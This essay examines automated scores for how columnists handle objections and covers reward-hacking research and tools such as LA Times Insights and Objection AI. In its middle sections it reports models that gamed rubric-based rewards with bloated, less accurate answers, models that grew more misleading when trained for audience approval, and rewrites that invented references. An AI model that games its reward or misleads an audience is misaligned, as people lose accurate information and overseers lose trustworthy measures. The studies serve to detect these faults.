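A columnist who wants a high score for objection-handling has some easy options. One is a token concession, such as "Of course, no scheme is perfect". Another is to pick an easy opponent, as the columnist does who answers the cleaners' union on cameras and ignores its complaint about pay. A third is an all-purpose paragraph:

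"Critics say the congestion charge is unfair to low-paid workers, will push traffic into nearby streets and will hurt shops. These concerns deserve to be taken seriously, but careful design can address them."

Someone could write this all-purpose paragraph about any policy without knowing anything about it. Its three objections to the charge have weights of 4, 3 and 2 on the editor's list, out of a total of 10. A judge that gave half credit for such a vague answer would score the paragraph's coverage at 0.45, more than the 0.4 for the columnist who exempted low-paid workers from the charge.

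Writers might also adapt to what models find convincing. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments of whether an argument would change someone's mind with what had changed people's minds, and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and overlap with the topic, and less to novelty and emotion. A writer seeking a high score from such a model would add citations, repeat the words of the question, and perhaps cut a surprising argument.

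### How models write when nobody mentions a score

*Argument Collapse*, a June 2026 study by four researchers at the University of Maryland, compares essays by people and models on the same questions. The human essays are 1,039 short pieces, typically about 350 words, from 195 debates in the *New York Times* series Room for Debate, and 448 replies, typically 1,150 words, from 61 forums in *Boston Review*. Five models (versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax) wrote 23,381 essays.

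The researchers tested whether essays with the same main argument support it with the same reasons. They found 16 *New York Times* debates in which several people and all five models had defended the same main argument, and used a model to extract each essay's supporting reasons. They counted a reason as unique if it did not substantially overlap with any other reason from the same group in the same debate. By this measure, 41.0% of the human reasons were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. Asking the models for varied essays raised their figure to 22.9%.

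People tended to give specific cases, such as the flood protection that failed in Hurricane Sandy, while models tended to give general principles, such as the "significant externalities" of cybersecurity failures.

The study also labeled the role of each paragraph and counted how often one role followed another. In the *New York Times* debates, models followed a rebuttal directly with a proposal 36.1% of the time, compared with 18.2% for people. People were about twice as likely as models to write another paragraph of rebuttal (21.2% against 10.9%). The models seem to be answering critics in a single all-purpose paragraph before moving on.

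In the longer *Boston Review* essays, however, the gap in proposals almost disappeared (13.8% for models, 10.5% for people). Models were also more likely than people to continue a rebuttal into the next paragraph (52.0% against 32.4%). So models don't always move on quickly from objections, though they seem to in pieces the length of a short column.

None of these models was writing for a judge, so the study doesn't test what happens when writers aim at a score. It is still relevant because AI companies train their models partly on ratings of their answers, so the models' default style is already one that evaluators liked.

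The researchers also tried six automatic evaluators on the essays. All six tended to rate an essay higher if other writers had made the same main argument than if its main argument was unique, although for one evaluator the difference among human essays could have been chance. When a person and a model had made the same main argument, a judge using the 15 notions of argument quality from Wachsmuth's taxonomy rated the model's essay higher in 96.2% of debates. Only an evaluator trained on creative writing showed no preference between the person's essay and the model's.

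A columnist who cared about such a score would therefore have reason to make a familiar argument and let a model write it. This might not make the column worse, since the study measures the variety of arguments, not their quality, and some arguments are common because they are strong. But people who read many columns on one topic would see fewer different reasons.

Something similar could happen to the choice of objections. The researchers asked all five models for varied essays on the *New York Times* questions. Together, the essays included 98.1% of the main arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that only one person had made. If the same is true of objections, columnists who ask models which objections to answer will cover the familiar ones and often miss the unusual ones.

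### Asking a model to improve an argument

Many writers will ask a model to improve their draft. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) studied what models then change. They gave student essays and very short argumentative texts to models from 2024 or earlier and compared the originals with the rewrites on 57 measures.

The models shortened the student essays, merged sentences and chose longer words. Rewrites by the best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, had three to nine fewer sentences that software classified as premises, depending on the set of essays. Merging explains some of this drop, because a sentence that contains two reasons is counted once.

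The rewrites often left the weak points unchanged. One student essay claimed that self-driving cars could get confused by GPS trackers and drive down stairs. Llama neither explained the claim nor removed it. When an original essay cited references, Llama sometimes invented more.

Even so, models' scores for persuasiveness and coherence rose in almost every case. Two human reviewers, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the rewrite 79% of the time on average. But they agreed with each other on only 66% of texts, about the same as the 67% expected if each had picked the rewrite at random 79% of the time. Both reviewers seem to have liked the rewrites in general, but they didn't seem to agree on which texts had improved.

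Current models would surely catch more of the weak points. But an edit can raise a model's score and please a human reader without improving a bad argument, and a writer who sees the score go up may think the argument is now sound.

### Text trained to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to compete for approval. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, gave their thoughts and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred, and in one variant also on the audience's thoughts. GPT-4o checked the results for misleading content.

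The results for that variant were:

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign statements, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Campaign statements, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media posts, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media posts, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Sales pitches, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
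| Sales pitches, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Misleading content became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. The paper's abstract oversimplifies the trade-off by pairing Llama's 4.9-point gain in the elections task with a 22.3% rise in disinformation that came from Qwen under the other training method.

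The campaign statements also show how aiming for approval can affect how opponents are represented. Before training, the model described one candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, it described the candidate as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The second version may well be more rousing, but it attributes an extreme aim to a loosely defined group, as a hollow man does.

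El and Zou tested only one of these cases, Llama's sales pitches, with real people. People chose the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, almost exactly the simulated figure. So the training made the pitches more appealing to people, but it also made them slightly less honest. Asking people only which version they preferred would have missed the drop in honesty.

### Text trained to satisfy a rubric

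Detailed criteria might be harder to exploit than a vague target like approval. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge model marked as met, much like the formula for coverage.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. With the rubrics, they chose the trained model's answers to the medical questions 85.8% of the time, but without the rubrics they chose the original model's 78.4% of the time. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

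Since the same models made both comparisons, the rubrics were the main problem here. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% depended on whether the content was correct or whether the answer avoided something bad. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this is because people can list what an answer should include, but not all the ways it can be bloated or subtly false. They did not test this by changing the balance.

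A score for coverage of objections has the same imbalance. It rises with each objection the essay answers but doesn't fall when the essay misquotes an opponent, invents a critic or adds three paragraphs of padding. A publisher who uses it would need to subtract points for these faults or report a separate score for how accurately the essay represents opponents.

The judge used in training also made mistakes, and Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 of them. In 36% of cases, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer didn't state. In the other 29%, it accepted text that was on the right subject but didn't make the required point. The paragraph about unnamed critics of the congestion charge could get undeserved credit through all three kinds of mistake, because it raises objections without answering them, hints at a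 solution it doesn't state, and stays on the subject.

These mistakes became more common as the model learned, at least with a weak judge. When GPT-4o-mini judged answers to the medical questions, the three leading models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned credits at the start of training and 65% at the end. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The stronger judge also cut the loss in overall quality by more than half on medical questions and by about four-fifths on science questions, so a publisher has a good reason to pay for a better model.

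Some of what models learn this way would look odd in a column. *Writing-Zero* (2025) compared two ways of training a model for creative writing. The model trained on a simple numerical reward wrote 45% more and added seven times as much text explaining or praising its own work. In a column, such text might read "I have now dealt with every serious objection to this proposal".

Neither study included human ratings of the trained models' texts, and training exploits a scoring model's flaws far more thoroughly than a columnist could by trial and error. But a columnist can use a language model as a ghostwriter, and a company could sell one trained to raise a popular score.

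### Does a good rubric teach good habits?

Defenders of scoring can reply that people learn by aiming at a good target. If a score leads columnists to look for the best objection and answer it, they are doing what the publisher wanted.

The Argument makes a similar optimistic case about AI help in general. It predicts that AI will improve the worst arguments, which will force the best ones to improve too. It also predicts that readers will have to choose between the arguments themselves, since everyone will be able to sound cogent. This corresponds to the first row of the table above, where everyone adds the same amount and the ranking stays the same. That requires writers to use AI about equally, but at present some use it for everything and others refuse to use it at all.

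The best evidence that writers learn from rubrics comes from *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 48 people revised essays with one of three kinds of help from a language model: general comments, rubric scores, or rubric scores with an explanation of each score and suggested edits. On a 100-point scale, revisions gained 16.2 points with general comments, 23.8 with rubric scores alone, and 30.8 with scores, explanations and suggested edits.

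Bai and colleagues also compared how much people could improve an essay before and after working with the tool. The gain was 9.7 points for the group with the fullest help and 4.2 for the group with general comments, so people seem to have learned something they could reuse.

But a language model awarded all these points. Two writing tutors checked the scoring, and the model's total scores agreed closely with theirs (a weighted kappa of 0.88). Agreement on content was 0.53, lower than for organization, vocabulary or language use. The rubric had no line for objections, which would count toward content if they counted at all. One participant complained that the tool kept producing longer text without adding content.

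*The Brand War* (2026) describes a smaller test, a writing game for 29 students in Taiwan. GPT-4.1 gave the students higher scores with each revision, and its last scores correlated with their instructor's at 0.72. Students who used the AI feedback did not do significantly better than those who didn't, but the study was too small to show much either way.

Marc Watkins, quoted by Downes (2026) in *What Happens When Grading Costs Almost Nothing?*, warns students that writing to please a machine starts "a feedback loop that may not benefit your learning". He says the long-form writing many college courses ask for needs close reading, several drafts and, above all, time. A student can skip all of that and still satisfy the criteria. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, a study of Estonia's school-leaving exam, reports nearly perfect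 marks for GPT-4.1 essays written from a prompt that told the model to optimize for each criterion. It notes that students could in principle do the same, since the criteria are public.

The reply seems right for criteria that are hard to meet without thinking about an opponent's reasons. A columnist has to find an opponent and consider their argument to meet "quotes a named opponent's main reason and says what would have to change if it is correct", but can meet "acknowledges opposing views" with a single sentence. Even under the better criterion, the columnist can pick an easy opponent unless someone else chooses the objections.

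### Changing or hiding the criteria

If writers learn to exploit a fixed rubric, one could keep changing the rubric. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on language models in *Rubric Dropout*. They first trained a model on fixed medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%.

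Yang and colleagues then repeated the training while dropping a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. On science questions, where the decline was steepest, Claude's score fell from its peak by 21.5 points with the full rubric, 18.0 with 30% of the criteria dropped and 16.4 with 50% dropped. This simple change helped, but most of the decline remained.

Random selection of criteria might have less effect on columnists. If a publisher announces ten criteria and scores each column on a random five, each criterion still counts as much on average, relative to the others, as it did when all ten were scored. A columnist who knows all ten and cares about their long-run average score has no reason to write differently. Random selection does make a single column's score less predictable, which might discourage a columnist who relies on one trick.

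Keeping some criteria secret would make them harder to aim at, but writers could still learn from their scores what works. Secrecy would also remove one of the main safeguards against a bad judge, because people couldn't dispute criteria they hadn't seen. A compromise would be to publish the criteria but not which model applies them.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) offers some support for that. A model trained against a small Qwen judge learned to write very long replies, repeat recent turns of the conversation and put several alternative answers in parentheses. These tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used in the training. But Claude is also a much stronger model, so the difference may be due to its ability and not to the change of judge.

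### Repairing the rubric first

Another approach is to find a rubric's weaknesses before writers do. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs these defects before training begins, and presents this as a complement to methods such as dropping criteria at random.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) adjusts rubrics until they agree with expert writing. In its test, a model wrote a section of a real academic paper, and the published section served as the standard. Ordinary LLM judges preferred the model's version in 63.5 to 84.6% of cases. After the researchers tuned the rubrics on a set of well-written human sections, the judge scored the human versions higher, including for papers outside that set.

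For columns, an editor could collect good and bad examples of answered objections and revise the rubric until the judge told them apart. The all-purpose paragraph about critics should be among the bad ones. This would catch the tricks the editor had thought of. To find others, the editor could offer a prize for the worst column that gets a top score.

### Human readers

A magazine could use the model only to make a shortlist. Suppose people read the ten highest-scoring essays out of a hundred and always recognize the best of them. With honest scores, the expected quality of their choice is about 2.4 standard deviations above average, close to the 2.5 that a perfect judge would achieve. In the worst case in the table, where the top-scoring essay was 0.87 below average, the readers would find one about 0.9 above average. At ten minutes an essay, the reading takes less than two hours.

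A publisher can also check whether the judge still works. If the correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.54, as it does in the table when writers exploit the judge in ways unrelated to quality, the publisher would need human ratings for about 55 new essays to have an 80% chance of noticing. The essays should be a random sample, because the correlation among top scorers would be lower even if the judge still worked.

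Human ratings depend on who the readers are and what they are asked. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, ran 192 debates between people and models on a British political topic. Crowd workers found the models more persuasive than the people. A system based on formal argumentation theory, which determines who wins logically, ranked the models much lower, and the human debaters were competitive with them. The gap between the two assessments was even larger for models with extra tools for retrieving information or working in teams. The formal system may have flaws of its own, but the result suggests that crowd workers can reward the same fluency that an LLM judge does.

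Experts may do better. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), they ranked literature reviews written by people first. An LLM judge rating overall usefulness gave the human reviews an Elo rating of 310 and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. By the usual Elo formula, that gap means the judge would prefer a human review to one of GPT-5.2's about once in 280,000 comparisons. The judge agreed moderately with the experts on whether a review covered the right papers, but much less on whether it supported its claims.

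The best readers to spot-check objection-handling are probably people who hold the objection, as long as they don't know whose score is at stake. They have the least reason to accept a smooth dismissal, and they know whether the columnist chose an easy version of the objection to answer.

### Feedback without ranks

The last defense is to remove the reason for cheating. If only the writer sees the score, raising it with a trick won't win readers or status. Writers may still chase the number, as people do with step counters. In the study by Bai and colleagues, one person who had received general comments and a score wanted to give up because the score didn't change after the edits. A tool could list the objections that the draft hasn't answered instead of giving a score, so that the writer knows what to work on without having a number to maximize.

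But private feedback helps only writers who want it. A columnist who profits from knocking down straw men has no reason to ask a model for better objections. Public scores could reach that columnist, and Forethought hopes that visible checks will put pressure on writers who mislead. But public scores would also give the columnist a reason to add a "Critics say" paragraph just to raise the score.

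## Tools already used on published writing

At least four tools have assessed published writing or the comments beneath it: RoastMyPost, the *Los Angeles Times*'s Insights, Objection AI and Logora. None of them scores how well a writer answers objections, but each shows, or once showed, automated judgments to authors or readers, and such a score could go wrong in some of the same ways. Most of what we know about these tools comes from users' comments, press reports and the companies' own descriptions. These sources can show that a kind of error occurs, but not how often.

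### Comments on blog posts

RoastMyPost is a free, experimental website that comments on blog posts. It has several evaluators, and users choose which to run. One looks up factual claims on the web, another looks for fallacies, and others check spelling, arithmetic, forecasts and links. An "epistemic auditor" reads the whole post and gives it a numerical rating and up to five comments. At launch, nearly all of this ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model.

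Most of the evaluators split a post into chunks and check each chunk separately. This takes little compute and works for spelling, but it works badly for arguments, because a writer may state an opponent's view in the third paragraph and answer it in the tenth. A checker given only the third paragraph could attribute the opponent's view to the writer.

One user had a similar problem when the tool marked the main thesis of a post as false and cited as proof most of the arguments the post was rebutting. Web searches may have contributed, since a search on a disputed question tends to return the common view. If so, the tool would be most likely to mark a post as false when it argues against the common view, even if it answers that view well.

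Another author found that most of the flags on a post were misunderstandings, about 60% of them from the fallacy checker and 40% from the fact checker. In one case, the fact checker seems to have confused the number of animals killed with the number alive at any one time. In another, it stopped after a short search found official statements denying the use of aggressive tactics. The developer said a few more searches would probably have fixed the second error but would also have cost more.

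The developer also pointed out that the fact checker had confirmed most of the claims in the post. The author replied that this is no help if the checker also rejects some true claims and seldom finds a false one. Some invented figures show why careful writers would feel this most. Suppose a checker catches two-thirds of false claims and wrongly flags a tenth of true ones:

| Post with 100 claims | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
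|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (3 false) | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| Careless (30 false) | 20 | 7 | 74% |

RoastMyPost raises a significant number of false alarms, according to its makers. They say that people should review whatever it flags and that its results aren't reliable enough to have public authority. They list deciding what gets published as a possible future use.

Some users still found it worthwhile. It picked out confusing phrases and suggested further reading, and one writer of philosophy posts found it somewhat useful for seeing how readers might misunderstand a draft. Even a bad reading can help in this way, because if a model mistakes a summary of the other side for the writer's own opinion, a hurried reader might too.

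One user wanted to reply to the tool's comments, correct its mistakes and then see whether it could still find holes in the post. That would be especially useful for objections, because the writer could point to the paragraph that answers one and ask whether the answer is good enough.

These early reactions came from people who replied to the launch announcement. The developer planned to switch to newer models as they came out, so there may be fewer false alarms now.

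### Counterpoints in the *Los Angeles Times*

On March 3, 2025, the *Los Angeles Times* introduced Insights, which adds AI-generated notes to its opinion pieces. According to the Associated Press article *Don't like a columnist's opinion?*, readers who click a button see a political label for the column, a summary of it and an opposing viewpoint. Patrick Soon-Shiong, who owns the paper, had blocked its endorsement of Kamala Harris the previous fall and said he didn't want the opinion pages to be an echo chamber.

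The LA Times's labels place a piece on a five-step scale from left to right and come from a partnership with the startup Particle.news. The newspaper also uses Perplexity, an AI search company, to identify the ideas in a piece. TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK* reports that editors and journalists do not review the results before publication.

Insights adds the other side to one-sided columns instead of giving them a low score. According to the Los Angeles Times' page *L.A. Times Insights*, the analysis doesn't judge the quality of a piece. A columnist therefore gets no credit for answering the main objection, and a note may even repeat that objection as if the columnist had ignored it.

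### The Ku Klux Klan column

The tool ran into trouble within a day, over a column Gustavo Arellano had written on February 25 about Anaheim, a city near Los Angeles that in the 1920s removed four council members with ties to the Ku Klux Klan. The current council had not recognized the hundredth anniversary of the removal. Arellano called the Klan's presence a "stain" on the city's history, according to The Decoder's *LA Times AI tool lasts just one day*.

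Insights added two notes to this column under the heading "Different views on the topic". According to the first, some local histories trace the Klan of the 1920s to "white Protestant culture" reacting to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". According to the second, critics think attention to the Klan's past influence distracts from the diverse city Anaheim is today, and some residents see recent Klan rallies as isolated incidents.

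Ryan Mac, a *New York Times* reporter, noticed the notes on March 4, and the *Los Angeles Times* took them down within hours. Soon-Shiong did not know about them until hours after they appeared, according to a CNN headline in the AI Incident Database.

Many news reports said that the AI had defended the Klan. Arellano disagreed. In a second column on March 7, he pointed out that the reports had quoted only part of the first note, and he italicized its last four words, "minimizing its ideological threat". With those words, the note seems to criticize the local histories for playing down the danger. The Associated Press also left those words out when quoting the note. Futurism cited Arellano in saying that the notes weren't exactly wrong.

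Hector Becerra, the paper's managing editor, also said that the note did not defend the Klan. In a staff meeting described in TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter*, he blamed the misreading on the note's passive and "almost, like, backwards" wording and said that the coverage had made him angry.

Arellano and Becerra are right about the sentence, but the paper still made a mistake by publishing it under the heading "Different views". Readers expect a note with that heading to give a view that somebody holds and might defend, but this one described such a view and criticized it in the same sentence. A check that only compared the note with its sources could easily have missed this mismatch between the sentence and its heading. Whether a column against the Klan needs a counterpoint at all is a separate question that depends on when opposing views merit space.

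Arellano still had little regard for the tool. He recalled predicting that any AI the paper used on its opinion pieces would "self-immolate the moment it encountered one of mine".

### What the newsroom objected to

The paper's union had raised concerns about outside AI tools commenting on its journalism. The union's vice chair, Matt Hamilton, said it supported efforts to distinguish news from opinion but doubted analysis "unvetted by editorial staff" would do much to increase trust in the media. The union also thought the money would be better spent on journalists.

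Having an editor read the notes might not have cost much. Suppose Insights wrote four notes for each of 20 columns a week, and one note in 200 was seriously misleading. The paper would then publish a bad note about every two and a half weeks. An editor who spent two minutes on each note would need less than three hours a week to check them all. (These numbers are invented, but the paper could work out its own from a sample.)

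Other writers had a better experience. Matt Lewis, a conservative columnist who had just joined the paper, told the Associated Press that the counterpoints on his work were "very fair". He had argued in his column that callousness was central to the second Trump administration and that cruelty eventually reaches everyone once it becomes normal. One counterpoint was that supporters of limits on birthright citizenship and refugee admissions see them as closing loopholes and protecting American workers. That may be a fair account of what supporters think, but it doesn't answer Lewis's argument about cruelty, because a policy can close a loophole and still be cruel.

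Lewis's approval is also weak evidence that the counterpoints were fair to the people they described, because he was the columnist. Supporters of the policies would have been better judges.

### Political labels

Lewis calls himself a Reagan Republican, but Insights labeled the same column "center-left". He guessed that it did so because he had criticized Trump. The label may have described the column reasonably well, since conservatives can make arguments that are more common on the left, but readers could easily mistake it for a description of the author.

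Labels might also make readers harder to persuade, as Benton (2025) argues in *There's another reason the L.A. Times' AI-generated opinion ratings are bad*. A conservative persuaded by an unlabeled column has only changed their mind about one policy, but agreeing with a column labeled "center-left" can feel like going over to the other side.

This is a serious objection to a tool meant to reduce polarization, though it matters less if readers see the label only when they click a button, as they did in spring 2025. The paper could test it by showing some readers a column with the label and others the same column without it, and asking both groups about the policy before and after. A fairness score could have the opposite effect, because readers might be more willing to consider a column from the other side if they saw that people on their own side thought it treated them fairly.

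TheWrap reported in April 2025 that the paper was still using Insights on other opinion pieces after the Klan episode. The paper's page about Insights was still up in late July 2026 and described it in the present tense, so it was probably still running then, although companies sometimes leave such pages up after dropping a feature. The separate "bias meter" that Soon-Shiong had wanted, a graphic gauge of the kind some news-rating sites use, never launched.

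### Rulings on news reports

Objection AI, which launched on April 15, 2026, sold verdicts on whether statements in the media were true. Its founder, the lawyer Aron D'Souza, had been behind the lawsuit that bankrupted the gossip site Gawker in 2016. The billionaire investor Peter Thiel funded that lawsuit and also backed Objection.

A customer, called an objector, chose a published statement, explained what they took it to mean and paid for an investigation. The author could retract the statement, correct it or apologize, and if the objector accepted, the case ended. Otherwise, investigators collected evidence and an "AI Tribunal" ruled the statement true or false or found the evidence insufficient, according to Objection's *Objector FAQ*. The ruling was binding if everyone had agreed to take part. Objection published the ruling even if the author had not agreed.

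Each ruling also changed the author's score on the Honor Index, which Objection describes as a long-term reputation score from 0 to 1,000 that reflects accuracy, sourcing and good faith.

Popular Information's *An oligarch’s dystopian scheme to discredit journalism with AI* gave the starting price as $2,000 at launch. The packages in Objection's *Understanding Pricing and How Costs Are Calculated* cost more:

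| Package | Price | Investigators | Counter-posts on social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | $2,500 | Early in their careers | None listed |
| Professional | $5,000 | From journalism, law enforcement or intelligence | 50 a day, ending 24 hours after the verdict |
| Elite | $15,000 | Formerly of the FBI, CIA or NSA | 200 a day for 30 days after the verdict |

The counter-posts were automatic replies to social media posts about the objector, and they gave the latest details of the case. At the top price, there could be 6,000 of them in the month after a verdict. Under the $5,000 package, they seem to have started before the verdict, so people could read about the accusation many times before anyone had ruled on it.

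Objection's *Pricing* says that 70% of the fee went to the investigators whose evidence "materially supported" the ruling, and that customers did not control what investigators concluded. Investigators therefore had no direct reason to favor the customer, but they did have a reason to find something decisive, because an investigator who honestly found nothing might have earned less.

### Disputes about what a sentence means

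One part of Objection's procedure is relevant to straw men. An author who thought the objector had misread the statement could submit the intended meaning. An AI then proposed its own reading, and the objector chose whether the case would use the AI's reading or the author's. Objection's *Author FAQ* says this ensured that the tribunal judged statements on their "intended or most defensible meaning".

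It didn't ensure that, because the objector chose the reading and had a reason to pick whichever was easier to refute. The idea is still good for a tool that scores how columnists treat opponents, as long as the person who benefits from a bad reading isn't the one who chooses it. Before scoring a column, the tool could ask the cleaners' union whether the columnist had understood its complaint, and ask the columnist whether a careless-looking sentence meant what it seemed to.

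### Documents and anonymous sources

Objection ranked evidence by how close it was to the event. Primary documents such as court filings, emails and transaction records counted most, and anonymous sources "lacking a traceable origin" counted least, according to The Intercept's *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism*. An author defending a story might have to provide attributed quotes and a way to verify that they had contacted their sources. The author also had the burden of proof, according to Objection's *Glossary*, so a reporter with a true story but only confidential sources could fail to prove it.

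D'Souza's reason was that readers can't question an anonymous source. He also compared journalism unfavorably with science, which he said has peer review and uses no anonymous sources. Salon (2026) replies that reporting on Watergate and early reports of torture at Abu Ghraib relied on anonymous sources. Chris Vlasto, a former head of investigations at ABC News, told SAN (*This startup wants AI to police the media*) that the network's lawyers and standards teams vetted such reports and required corroboration.

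Corroboration is hard to fit into a ranking of types of evidence. Suppose a source is three times as likely to make an allegation if it is true as if it is false. One such source turns even odds into 3 to 1, and six independent sources turn them into 729 to 1 (3⁶). But if all six heard the story from the same colleague, the odds are only about 3 to 1. The number of sources and their independence can matter more than whether they are anonymous.

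D'Souza could answer that outsiders can't check whether sources are independent without knowing who they are. That difficulty is a reason to rule the evidence insufficient, but not to lower a reporter's score.

Critics said the system would discourage whistleblowers. One test case was an article in *The Atlantic* that cited more than two dozen anonymous sources and accused the FBI director, Kash Patel, of erratic behavior and heavy drinking. Patel denied the claims and sued for $250 million. D'Souza thought Objection should settle disputes like this one. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the article showed what the public would lose without anonymous sources. When SAN asked about an Iranian dissident who would be in danger if named, D'Souza said he admired people who speak publicly.

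Objection itself kept some names secret. One case was about a claim in the British newspaper *The Mirror* that Amazon staff had to keep working around a dead colleague, and its page listed an "anonymous investigator". D'Souza said that a rich person might try to bribe an investigator, and that the name would be released at the end. Reporters also keep sources anonymous to protect them from powerful people, but they can't promise to name them a few days later.

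The same case shows that ranking sources by their closeness to the event doesn't help if nobody collects the closest one. The evidence listed included outlets that had repeated the claim, but not the original report by The Western Edge, an investigative outlet. The investigation was still open, so someone may have been planning to add it.

### The founder's case and the critics'

D'Souza mainly argued that people hurt by a false story have no affordable remedy. Suing for defamation takes years and costs far more than $2,000, while Objection promised an answer in as little as three days. He also pointed to low trust in the media. In a 2025 Gallup poll, only 28% of Americans expressed trust in it. Viet Dinh, Fox's former top lawyer, supported the project.

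Less persuasively, D'Souza told Gary Baum of *The Hollywood Reporter* that many journalists are "more powerful than billionaires" because a single article can wreck the life of someone with no media skills (quoted in Roush, 2026, *The website putting journalists on trial*). That may be true of some people, but billionaires can afford publicists and lawyers, and charging per complaint favors them further. One early customer, Purdue Pharma heir Michael Sackler, paid to have Objection assess an article that Baum had written about him five years before. beSpacific's *Peter Thiel-Backed Tribunal Is Putting Journalists on Trial* gives Baum's account of getting the email.

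D'Souza also argued that AI is more consistent than human judges, who get tired and hungry and may go easier on attractive defendants. He pointed to a University of Chicago paper in which a GPT model cited precedent in 99% of cases, compared with 61% for human judges. The paper rejects the conclusion that the model was the better judge, and compares its decision-making to a law student's. A court can also apply a rule consistently when it should make an exception, and following precedent is a different skill from deciding whether a news report is true.

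Objection used models from several companies, according to Salon, but they would all have worked from the same evidence, ranked the same way. If the ranking undervalued confidential sources, adding more models would not have corrected this.

Ruane made a similar point about bias, saying that people decide what an algorithm should prioritize. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation called the project "a recipe for chilling press freedoms" and for sending mobs after journalists. She said she would worry more about AI making the verdicts look objective if she thought anyone would take them seriously.

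The company Objection said its safeguards were fees to deter frivolous complaints, measures to slow down coordinated campaigns, and a ban on anonymous participants. A $2,500 fee does deter frivolous complaints, but it also deters people who care a great deal about a complaint and can't afford the fee.

### What happened to Objection

Objection had promised that each verdict would be part of a permanent public record, but it took its site down in late May, about six weeks after the launch. The company replaced the site with a notice that it was rebuilding "due to feedback". D'Souza told The Intercept that the team was reworking the site because customers had asked for more complex investigations and were willing to pay much more for them. No relaunch seems to have been reported by early December 2026.

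Because Objection has such a short history, it mainly provides evidence about how people might design and use such a service, and little about how accurate AI rulings on the news would be. Testing their accuracy would require a set of disputed statements that later proved true or false, including some that relied on confidential sources when they first appeared.

### From factual claims to the treatment of opponents

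Objection accepted challenges to factual claims, including those implied by headlines or framing, but not to opinions. A misquotation is a factual claim about what someone said, so the cleaners' union could have challenged a column for saying the union opposed all traffic rules, but not for leaving out the union's best objection.

Its preference for documents would also be a problem for fairness scores. One columnist describing opposition to a congestion charge might quote a union's published statement. Another might interview a cleaner who fears losing her job, won't give her name, and explains the problem better than the union does. A judge that relies only on documents would treat the first description as more credible, even if most cleaners preferred the second.

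The Honor Index can also mislead because complaints decide which texts get judged. Suppose two reporters each publish 1,000 factual claims, of which 20 are false. One writes about gardening, and nobody complains. The other writes about billionaires, who pay to challenge ten of the false claims and ten of the true ones. Even with a perfect judge, the second reporter loses half of the rulings, so a score based on them could make that reporter look unreliable even though both have the same error rate. A publisher who wants to compare how columnists treat opponents should score a random sample of each one's columns rather than wait for complaints.

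### Points for reader comments

Logora provides software for structured debates among a publisher's readers. It gives every comment a score from 0 to 100, and the comments with the highest scores appear at the top of each side of the debate. Logora's *Argument quality score* lists four components:

- Moderation: the comment has to pass a check by AI and human moderators, and anything below 50 fails.
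- Sourcing: a comment can gain up to 20 points for sources on a list that the publisher has approved.
- Other readers: upvotes, activity in response to the comment, and replies that themselves score well all count.
- Journalists: a comment gains if a journalist recommends, pins or quotes it.

None of these components directly measures whether a comment answers the other side. For example, one comment might support a congestion charge with a link to an approved newspaper and ignore everyone who disagrees. Another might have no link but answer the complaint about low-paid workers by proposing a sensible exemption. If the two were otherwise equal, the first could score 20 points higher.

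Some claims need a source, but many good answers to objections consist of reasoning. The publisher's list could also leave out organizations that opponents trust, which would make it easier for one side to gain the points.

Logora says that ordering comments by time or votes, as is usual, rewards volume over substance. But its own score includes votes. Comments near the top get seen more and can collect more votes and replies, so visibility alone might preserve an early lead of a few points all day. Response activity is also ambiguous, because people reply to provocative comments as well as thoughtful ones.

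Ranking each side separately is a good feature. If 80% of a newspaper's readers support the charge and vote for comments they agree with, a single list could have only supporters at the top. With two lists, readers can at least find the opponents' most popular arguments. The publisher could improve on this by separately counting the upvotes each comment gets from the other side. If opponents of the charge upvote a comment that supports it, the comment probably treats them fairly, or at least makes a point they respect.

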